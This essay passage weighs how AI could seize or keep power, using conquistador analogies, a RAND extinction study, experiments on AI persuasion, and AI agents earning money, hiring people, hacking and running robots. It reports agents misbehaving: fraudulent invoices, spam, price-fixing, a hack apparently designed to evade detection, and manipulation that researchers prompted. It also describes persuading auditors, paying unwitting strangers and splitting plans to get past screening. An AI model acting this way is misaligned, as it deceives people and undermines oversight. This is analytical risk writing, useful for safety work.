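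Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He arranged a meeting with the emperor, Atahualpa, ambushed the emperor's attendants and captured him. For months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner, then killed him and allied with some of the Inca generals. The Spanish needed another four decades to put down the last resistance.

In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing the most important ports. He had largely succeeded by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, though some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

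Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He credits the Europeans with greater diplomatic and strategic cunning, which came from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for generations. The Europeans' opponents had never dealt with anyone like them.

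He concludes that an AI with a modest advantage in technology and cunning might take over, even if it began with very little of the world's power. In a discussion with readers of the essay, he said the lesson was that a small force can take over a region 10,000 times its size. In a world of 8 billion people, that force would number 800,000, which is half the number of copies in the earlier example of a single training run.

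### Allies, disease and steel

The Spanish didn't win alone, so that ratio is misleading. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, historian Matthew Restall shows that native and black allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors. Many native people saw the conquest as a civil war among themselves in which the Spanish played an important but secondary part.

Kokotajlo's own figures show how much Cortés depended on native allies. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Spaniards made up about 1% of his army, and the two armies may have been about the same size. Cortés persuaded a huge number of people who already hated the Aztecs to fight alongside him, so he didn't have to defeat a force hundreds of times larger than his own. The Spanish later betrayed these allies.

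Kokotajlo accepts that allies were crucial and thinks they could be for AI too. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating other people until the advisers are the real rulers, rather than robots fighting humans. How many allies an AI could win this way depends on how persuasive it is.

Disease is a harder objection to answer. According to StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, political scientist Jason Sharman argues that disease was more decisive than military superiority in the Americas. One of Kokotajlo's readers thought most historians would agree.

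Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the capital, and that it killed his allies as well as his enemies. He argued that even if disease destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, a small force would still have beaten one a thousand times its size. The reader answered that a society that loses 90% of its people can hardly function. For a while Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he removed the limit after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

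His timing is right, but Cortés had also lost the city by then, and he captured it only after smallpox had struck. The Inca Empire was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Only Afonso succeeded without an epidemic, and he took ports rather than empires. According to the New York Journal of Books' review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, Europeans in Asia knew they couldn't defeat the great empires there and deferred to them. So none of the three cases shows a small force conquering a healthy empire.

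Historians also disagree about weapons. Restall thinks the long steel sword mattered more than guns or horses. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, agrees that the sword was effective but disputes Restall's attempt to play down the superiority of Spanish arms. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman argues that European expeditions overseas lacked the features that had transformed warfare in Europe, and gives more credit to their skill at finding local support.

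Pizarro's 168 men hadn't invented or made whichever weapon mattered most. Their equipment came from a large society, whose miners, smiths, horse breeders and shipbuilders had developed it over many generations. An AI could carry humanity's knowledge as easily as the conquistadors carried that equipment, but it would still have to get its weapons from somebody.

A society's form of government may matter too. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick list centralised native government among the usual explanations for the conquests. Pizarro gained great influence over an empire by capturing its emperor, whom so many people obeyed. The modern world has no single ruler, though a few companies' software runs on a large share of its computers.

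People can also learn from others' defeats. One comment on the essay contrasts the Aztecs with Japan, which faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s, modernised its army and economy, and kept its independence. Humanity has had years of warnings about AI but has no experience of fighting it.

The conquests are good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to surpass everyone together, since a modest advantage can be enough when the other side is divided and slow to understand the threat. But they offer little support for the idea that matching one person is enough, because Cortés may have been no cleverer than Aztec commanders and won with an army of allies and European technology. A comparable AI would need to be able to attract and then control a coalition, which puts the requirement somewhere between matching one person and surpassing all of humanity.

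### Killing everyone

Extinction requires much more than conquest. In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, set out to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They didn't ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, summarised it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

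| Route | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | no plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | possible extinction threat that the team couldn't rule out |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | true extinction threat, but AI's role in it is unclear |

Humans are hard to wipe out because there are so many of them in so many places. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. To kill everyone, an attacker would also have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. Vermeer's team concluded that none of these routes could cause extinction by accident.

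It also identified four things an AI would need: the aim of causing human extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The last is necessary because an AI that depended on human labour would destroy itself before it had killed everyone.

These conclusions are reassuring only about extinction. A nuclear war that some people survived would still far exceed Sotala's figure of 10 million deaths. RAND also considered the three methods mostly one at a time. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine them, and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

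The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later. Conquerors rarely kill all their opponents. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. The group argues that once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked to kill the remaining people.

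The order of events is plausible, but the ratio makes conquest look too easy. The German army had already invaded, and the Dutch knew Germany could bomb other cities too. They surrendered because of the harm Germany could still do, rather than the damage it had already done to Rotterdam. An AI would need a similarly believable threat and would have to stay in control for as long as its plan took.

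Sienicki and Sienicki separate extinction from two other permanent losses. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, or people might survive, perhaps comfortably, without any way to regain influence over their future. If E is any of these three outcomes and C is a worldwide catastrophe caused by AI, then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three outcomes after a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and Q is 95%. Catastrophes then contribute only half a percentage point to the risk of permanent loss. If there is also a 2% chance that people permanently lose control gradually, without any catastrophe, the total risk is 2.5%. Four-fifths of that risk comes from gradual loss of control, which doesn't require an AI to win a fight.

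## How much influence can AI gain by persuading people?

An AI that needed human allies, as Cortés did, would have to win them over by talking or writing to them. Fears about this usually combine three claims:

- AI can persuade a single listener better than any person could. This is the individual threshold applied to one skill.
- AI can talk to millions of people at once, so it could sway a whole country with only an ordinary campaigner's skill. It would approach the collective threshold by copying alone.
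- AI can win over a few people in important positions. It might do this without reaching either threshold, if it chose the right people and could contact them.

Experimenters have learned a lot about single listeners since 2025. They know much less about whole countries, and almost nothing about generals or engineers.

### One listener at a time

According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), some early studies found AI's messages at least as persuasive as people's, while others found them less persuasive.

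In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received the person's age, education, politics and other details. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds of people agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who had no details (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 had no details, the odds were only 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

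The paper originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal details than without them. Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026), after finding that the p-value was 0.07 rather than 0.04. They had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and later work suggests that this was a severe handicap.

Opinions about school uniforms can't be right or wrong, so debates like these don't show whether AI can make people believe something false. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this with a quiz. People chose between two answers to each of ten questions and earned money for correct answers. Meanwhile, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. The human persuaders earned money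 when they succeeded.

| Who was advising | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82% |
| A person, arguing for the right answer | 78% |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55% |
| A person, arguing for the wrong answer | 62% |

Claude was better than the human persuaders at convincing people of both right and wrong answers, but its advantage shrank during the quiz. Its lead began at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point with each question. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less afterwards (61% of the time, down from 73%). Similar attempts by human persuaders had no such effect. DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders, although it was also better at convincing people of wrong answers.

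People learned to distrust an unreliable AI within minutes, which is somewhat reassuring. But Claude argued for wrong answers about half the time, so they had many chances to catch it. They would have only one chance to catch an AI that lied once after months of telling the truth.

### Against the best human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can out-persuade individuals. Its four experiments included nearly 19,000 conversations with about 7,000 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI such as Claude, GPT or Grok.

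| Human persuaders | Points they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the policies and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best of them could win £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written in their place. No debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as AI's.

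The fourth experiment measured donations rather than opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

AI has therefore passed the individual threshold for persuading strangers by text, but it may not have done so in other settings. The comparison didn't include experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians, or anyone persuading their own friends or family. People might also be more persuasive in person.

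### More words rather than better ones

AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length. Normally, AI answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Multiplying average message length by average number of turns gives about 1,900 words per conversation for AI and 280 for the debaters.

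This is closer to what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence than to quality superintelligence, because the AI argued like a world-class debater but wrote far faster than any person can.

An earlier and much larger study pointed to the same cause. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. The average shift was 9.4 points. They then compared ways of making the models more persuasive:

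| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Software that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, on open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

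Most of the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them give more checkable claims, which weren't necessarily true. Using personal information had the smallest effect, although it is the method many people fear most. The software that picked replies made a model with only 8 billion parameters as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a government couldn't prevent persuasive AI by watching only the largest developers. With all the methods combined, the estimated shift in opinion was 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed.

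The evidence on what makes AI persuasive is mixed. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The same instruction to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no evidence that a conversation was more persuasive than a single generic message, whereas Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more effective.

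If AI's advantage comes mainly from the number of claims it makes, that advantage should grow slowly from here. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, so tripling the claims added about four points. At that rate, adding another four points would take about 111 claims in 14 minutes, and few people would read that many. A more capable model might find better arguments instead, but nothing in these experiments suggests that such a model is close to being irresistible.

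### Facts, falsehoods and pressure

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but the most persuasive combinations of methods produced 30% inaccurate claims, compared with the usual 16%. When the newer GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. A model the researchers told to invent information was no more persuasive than one they told to use real facts. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth.

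But false claims weren't less compelling either. In the 2026 experiments, people who heard more of them were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). The quiz takers could punish Claude for lying because they sometimes knew the answer, but few people know what a British housing policy costs. Knowledge gives a little protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 points among less-informed ones.

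AI can also pressure people instead of informing them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested this for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side, and others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers told the model to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In another, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone.

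In the policy conversations, Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not. But it often changed no more minds when told to manipulate than when not. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, and attacks on other groups with more. These are only correlations, because the researchers didn't assign the tactics at random.

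Gemini was much more effective than the cards on investments, less so on policy and least of all on health. A test of political persuasion therefore can't establish that a model is safe to give financial advice, or the reverse. Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and choices straight after the conversation, so the effects may not have lasted.

### From one conversation to a country

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with an AI supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Three exchanges of messages raised support for the AI's candidate by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. Most of the AI's claims were accurate, but those in favour of right-leaning candidates were less so. Smithsonian Magazine reports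 that opinions moved by 10 to 14 points on a less familiar question, whether Massachusetts should legalise psychedelic drugs.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. AI had no detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

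Some changes in belief last longer than others. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) mentions dialogues in which GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they held by about 21%, and the effect was still present two months later. A person who learns that a supposed fact is false may have less reason to change back than someone whose opinion has shifted slightly.

The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people take part:

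lasting change = immediate shift × share of people who have the conversation × share of the effect that lasts

No experiment measured what share of people would take part, so this estimate assumes 10%. With the figures from the 2026 experiments, average opinion would shift by 12.9 × 0.10 × 0.14, or about 0.18 points on a 100-point scale. With Lin's figures for the presidential election, it would shift by 2.5 × 0.10 × 0.33, or about 0.08 points after a month. Even if everyone took part, neither campaign would move average opinion by two points for long.

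A campaign could be more effective just before a vote. If the same 10% had their conversations the day before, little of the effect would fade by the time they voted, and the average shift would be about 1.3 points. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because someone can warm to a candidate without changing their vote, but a shift of 1.3 points might decide a close election.

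Ten per cent is a generous assumption. The participants earned about £12 an hour, and most people don't spend 14 minutes without being paid arguing with a chatbot about rail policy. Chen and colleagues' comparison with real campaign advertisements has the same weakness. On university fees for illegal immigrants, AI raised support by 20 percentage points and an advertisement by 13.5, but the advertisement took at most a minute, while a typical conversation had seven turns. The advertisement may have raised support more per minute.

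AI removes the shortage of persuaders. In a country with 50 million voters, reaching 10% of them, or 5 million people, would take nearly 600 canvassers talking full-time for a year. The 1.6 million AI copies in the earlier example could hold the same conversations in under an hour. A campaign would then have more persuaders than it could use, but no more listeners than before.

Opponents would also campaign, and if both sides used equally persuasive AI on the same voters, much of the effect would cancel out. This would protect an election better than it would protect humanity from AI, because AIs with different owners might all argue for giving AI more freedom.

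### The audience AI already has

People already come to AI, so it doesn't have to recruit listeners. More than a billion people use AI, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that hundreds of millions talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. They listen without being paid, and they often want advice.

A slight bias in everyday answers could therefore matter more than a campaign. If a popular chatbot moved half the population by one point and daily use kept the effect from fading, average opinion would move by half a point, nearly three times as much as in the 10% campaign. No one else would be in the conversation to argue the other side. The company that trained the model would choose the direction of the bias, unless the model had acquired one that the company hadn't noticed.

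No one knows whether repetition keeps the effect from fading. In the quiz, repeated contact made AI less persuasive, but only because people caught its errors. A bias shared by every copy would also be fairly easy to find, since anyone can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times. An AI that tried to sway only certain users, or did so only rarely, would be much harder to detect.

Emotional attachment could make people less critical of what an AI tells them. In the experiments, the AI was always a stranger, but messages from friends can be unusually effective. A chatbot that someone has confided in every night for a year may have more influence than any stranger, human or AI. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings they didn't test, so this worry is plausible but has little experimental support.

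There is already some evidence that attached users will defend a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. GPT-4o hadn't organised the protest, and wanting to keep a companion is very different from obeying one. But switching off a dangerous AI would be harder if millions of voters were attached to it.

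### Winning over a few people

An AI may not need to sway public opinion if it only needs an engineer to copy a file or an official to approve a contract. Getting these people's attention is then no obstacle, because some of them work with AI all day.

An AI could look for a helper by asking many people. If it asked 300 people who each had a 1% chance of agreeing, at least one probably would. But if each also had a 1% chance of reporting the approach, at least one report would be just as likely. Asking more people therefore helps the defenders as much as the AI, unless the AI can act before anyone takes the report seriously.

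An AI trying to stay hidden would do better to approach a few carefully chosen people, and persuasive skill matters more in that case. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with at most 34% for any group of human persuaders. If a plan required changing three opponents' minds, these rates would give AI an 11% chance of persuading all three and the best human group about a 4% chance. The real chances would surely be far lower, because changing one's mind about a policy carries no penalty, while helping an AI escape could lead to prison. An AI with money could also pay someone it had failed to convince.

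An AI has already won over an insider without trying to escape. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing the company's chatbot LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient. He argued its case in public and lost his job. Most of his colleagues disagreed with him, and he had no power to release LaMDA. But he was an expert, and LaMDA was far less capable than the models that now beat champion debaters.

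The people who check AI's work are the most obvious targets. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that an AI with bad goals could sway the judgement of those auditing it. Their results suggest that making the AI answer auditors briefly and slowly would be a partial defence. The AI would lose its advantage in volume, but it would still argue as well as a coached champion, and the auditors would learn less from it. The auditors could also ask a second AI to argue the other side, if they had reason to think the two weren't cooperating.

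### Altman's forecast

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", which he said might have some very strange outcomes. So far he has been right about the order. AI was beating elite debaters in experiments that began in October 2025, and a year later the best models still couldn't do a whole job at Epoch AI.

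It is less certain that the gap will count as "well before". If AI surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, which the AI Futures Project's forecasters think may well happen, the gap will be little more than two years. The order is also less remarkable than it sounds, because AI became superhuman at Go long before either.

As in the definitions of superintelligence, "superhuman" persuasion could mean outperforming one person or many people together. AI outperforms each human persuader that researchers have tested, by four to eight points in a text conversation. After five to ten months, its lead over individual persuaders was only 1.5 points. Parties, churches and newspapers combine the efforts of many people over many years, and no experiment has compared AI with them.

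The strange outcomes Altman describes would probably require more than persuasion. Cortés succeeded partly because he worked out which peoples hated the Aztecs and what to offer them. In the experiments, researchers chose the listeners, paid them to stay and told the AI what to argue for. An AI seeking power would have to do all of that itself, and today's models are worst at this kind of open-ended planning.

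## By what other routes can software act on the outside world?

Amodei thinks a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could take over the world even though its AIs would have no bodies. He considers their lack of bodies, a common objection to fears about AI, the best counterargument to his view. But he thinks the AIs could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could design and build more. He also doubts that they would need a physical presence at all, since people already do plenty of work for others they have never met.

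Besides persuading people to act, software can pay them, break into the computers they rely on, or operate machines directly. Today's AI is much better at some of these than at others.

### Earning money

An AI could make money honestly by finding something people will buy and selling it for more than it costs. Many people do this alone, so an AI at the individual threshold should be able to as well.

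In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI in real businesses, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. By December, with newer models and better tools, the loss-making weeks had mostly ended, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Making the AI check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price was one of the most useful changes. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped much less. It approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic notes that it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

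The shop's customers worked in the building, so the AI hardly had to look for them. Businesses that do have to look have done worse. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the best models each started five real businesses of their own devising. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a website, and could advertise but not send unsolicited messages. All 15 lost money:

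| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery times too literally. Fable's result is more informative. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses that people run. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $1,640, and its five businesses together would have lost only about $70, not counting the cost of filling the extra orders. The businesses also ran for only three days, and many human founders lose money for much longer. The models can't yet make a profit this way, but they don't seem far off.

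AI models haven't made money by cheating either, though the test of this was incomplete. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes giving seven models $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, so nobody knows how many people would have paid.

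Those seven agents also used about $2,800 of computing, or roughly $130 a day each, even though nearly all of them were inactive most of the time. An AI that covered its own computing costs would have to earn that much before it had any money to spend on a plan. Andon Labs' figures leave out computing, so the true losses were larger.

AI does make money in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* tracks scores on another Andon Labs test, in which each model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and has to cope with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. In a competitive version this August, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The competitors also tried to fix prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum it had proposed. This is weak evidence that AIs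 from different developers may not cooperate reliably with each other.

Running more copies of an AI that loses money would increase the losses, and even a profitable idea might not support many copies. Fable's funeral programmes brought in more revenue than any of its other products, but a million copies selling them would compete for the same bereaved families. A large population of AIs would need a large range of businesses, which is closer to running an economy than to running a shop. For now, the easiest way for an AI to get money is to receive it from someone who chooses to give it.

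### Hiring people

Andon Labs did so again in 2026, when it leased a shop in San Francisco and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a company card. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) says the founders want to learn what AI managers can and can't handle. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. After four months it was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*.

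Luna managed its staff kindly but poorly. It approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but forgotten it. It recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. They also formally employ all the staff, so Luna has never had to keep a workforce together by itself.

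Still, an AI hired the woman who unlocks the door every morning and stocks the shelves. Another of the company's agents advertised for a café barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026). A single AI that falls well short of the individual threshold already seems able to recruit people for ordinary jobs.

An AI can also hire people for one errand at a time. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets software advertise jobs and pay for them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 of its advertisements two weeks later. Ninety-nine were posted through channels built for software, though people could have used these too. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the typical job attracted 29 applications. But the site listed only 37 jobs as completed, and it had no record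 of a worker filling 35 of those. RentAHuman has since described more ambitious uses, including a laundromat that an AI manages.

Paying strangers avoids the main difficulty of persuading insiders. An engineer who helps an AI escape knows he is risking prison, but a courier who thinks he is delivering an ordinary parcel has no reason to refuse. Workers on the site see the task but not its purpose. The site labelled 300 of the 303 advertisers as human. Some jobs were already plainly abusive, such as paying people to open accounts or lend their identities. Luna's $100,000 would have paid for 4,000 jobs at $25 each.

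Some of this is easy to prevent. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the advertisements with one false alarm. But an AI could evade rules like these by dividing a harmful plan into requests that each look harmless.

The AI would then have to put the parts back together. A single AI can handle errands, but a weapons programme needs thousands of skilled people, who talk to one another, notice mistakes and eventually ask what they are making. Luna struggled to manage three shop assistants. An AI that could secretly direct thousands of scientists would have to match the managers of a large organisation as well as its other staff.

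### Breaking into computers

Breaking into a computer doesn't require a body. The attacker has to find a flaw in software, exploit it and avoid detection. Human criminals do this alone or in small groups, so a single AI as capable as a skilled person could too.

AI is probably closer to that level here than in business, because success is clear and an agent can try again after a failure. In July 2026, an AI model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News cites the incident as an example of agents acting in ways that seem designed to evade detection. OpenAI decided in August to restrict work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities, which suggests that the company takes the danger seriously.

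Running many copies of an AI helps more with hacking than with selling funeral programmes, because the copies can search for flaws separately. The nearly one thousand Linux vulnerabilities mentioned earlier show how much such a search can find. Defenders can run the same search and fix what they find, so the result depends partly on who has more computing power and how quickly people install the fixes. Owners of old equipment are often slow to install them, and some can't.

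A successful intruder could steal money, or run more copies of itself on somebody else's hardware and avoid the $130 a day. But it could use the hardware only until the owner noticed and shut the machines down. One skilled attacker can break into a company, but seizing computers around the world and keeping them as their owners tried to take them back would mean working against thousands of different networks at once. That would take a large coordinated group, or a system as capable as such a group.

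### Operating robots and laboratories

An AI can operate a machine that is already controlled by a computer if it has access to that computer. For example, it could direct a fleet of self-driving cars without human drivers, and it wouldn't have to be more capable than the software that drives them now. The hard part is getting access, whether the owner grants it or the AI steals it.

Most machines do only part of a job. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, describes a factory robot that does 90% of a task but needs a person to bring it the box of parts. An AI that took control of such a factory would still need that person. In laboratories, Amodei expects powerful AI to order materials and direct experiments through a computer, and an AI as able as one scientist could presumably run one laboratory's instruments this way. A million copies could plan more experiments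 but couldn't make cells grow faster.

Robots that can do any physical job would remove most of these limits. Companies are already making thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful yet. In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, and Lee disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is the robots' brains, while Lee puts more weight on their bodies. He says robots dance well, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and the human hand has a huge number of touch sensors to help with that. A human body also works for decades and heals itself, while a robot may need repairs after a few days.

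This disagreement matters a great deal for the individual threshold. If Cotra is right, an AI as able as a person could make existing robots useful almost as soon as it arrived, perhaps with a software update. If Lee is right, the robots would first need better hands and motors, however capable the AI was. Lee also allows that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs.

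### Doing without people

However an AI acts on the world, it depends on people to keep its computers running. In January 2026, Cotra proposed that forecasters watch for a completely self-sufficient AI population, which would no longer have this dependence. It would consist of AI systems and the chips, factories, power stations and robots that sustain them. If every human suddenly died, the AIs could go on copying themselves indefinitely. To do so, they would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to hold them.

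Ability alone wouldn't meet this definition. An AI might know how to maintain a power station but have no robots there because people still do the work. Cotra thinks the delay between having the ability and using it would be short, because companies would automate chip production as soon as they could.

AI's dependence on people gives them some protection. RAND's researchers concluded that an AI couldn't wipe people out while it still needed them, and an essay published by AI Impacts explains why that need would be hard to escape. The advanced chips an AI runs on last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. A very capable AI might work it all out, but it couldn't be sure it had succeeded without practice, and people would notice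 it practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it hiding its intentions.

Lee makes a similar point with a thought experiment. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. An AI couldn't wait that long, because if its chips lasted six years and their ages were evenly spread, half would be gone in three. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on the industry's unwritten knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, and that AIs may become very good at learning by trial and error.

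Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. He points to the delivery robots he saw at a university six years ago, which worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere but still haven't.

If robots did the work in Cotra's forecast, they would have to replace the tens of millions of people who she guesses are needed to sustain today's AI. For a rough estimate of how long that would take, suppose the number is 20 million, one robot replaces one person, and factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year after that. If the robots never wore out, there would be enough after about 11 years. If each lasted only a year, it would take about 12. Only very fragile robots would cause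 a long delay. If each lasted a week, it would take about 18 years, and factories would by then be making a billion a year. So durability may matter less to the date than Lee suggests, provided that production keeps doubling. His delivery robots are a reminder that it may not. Cotra also sees a second path, in which superintelligent AI invents tiny self-replicating machines and hardly needs robots, and nobody can say when that would happen.

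### Keeping people at work

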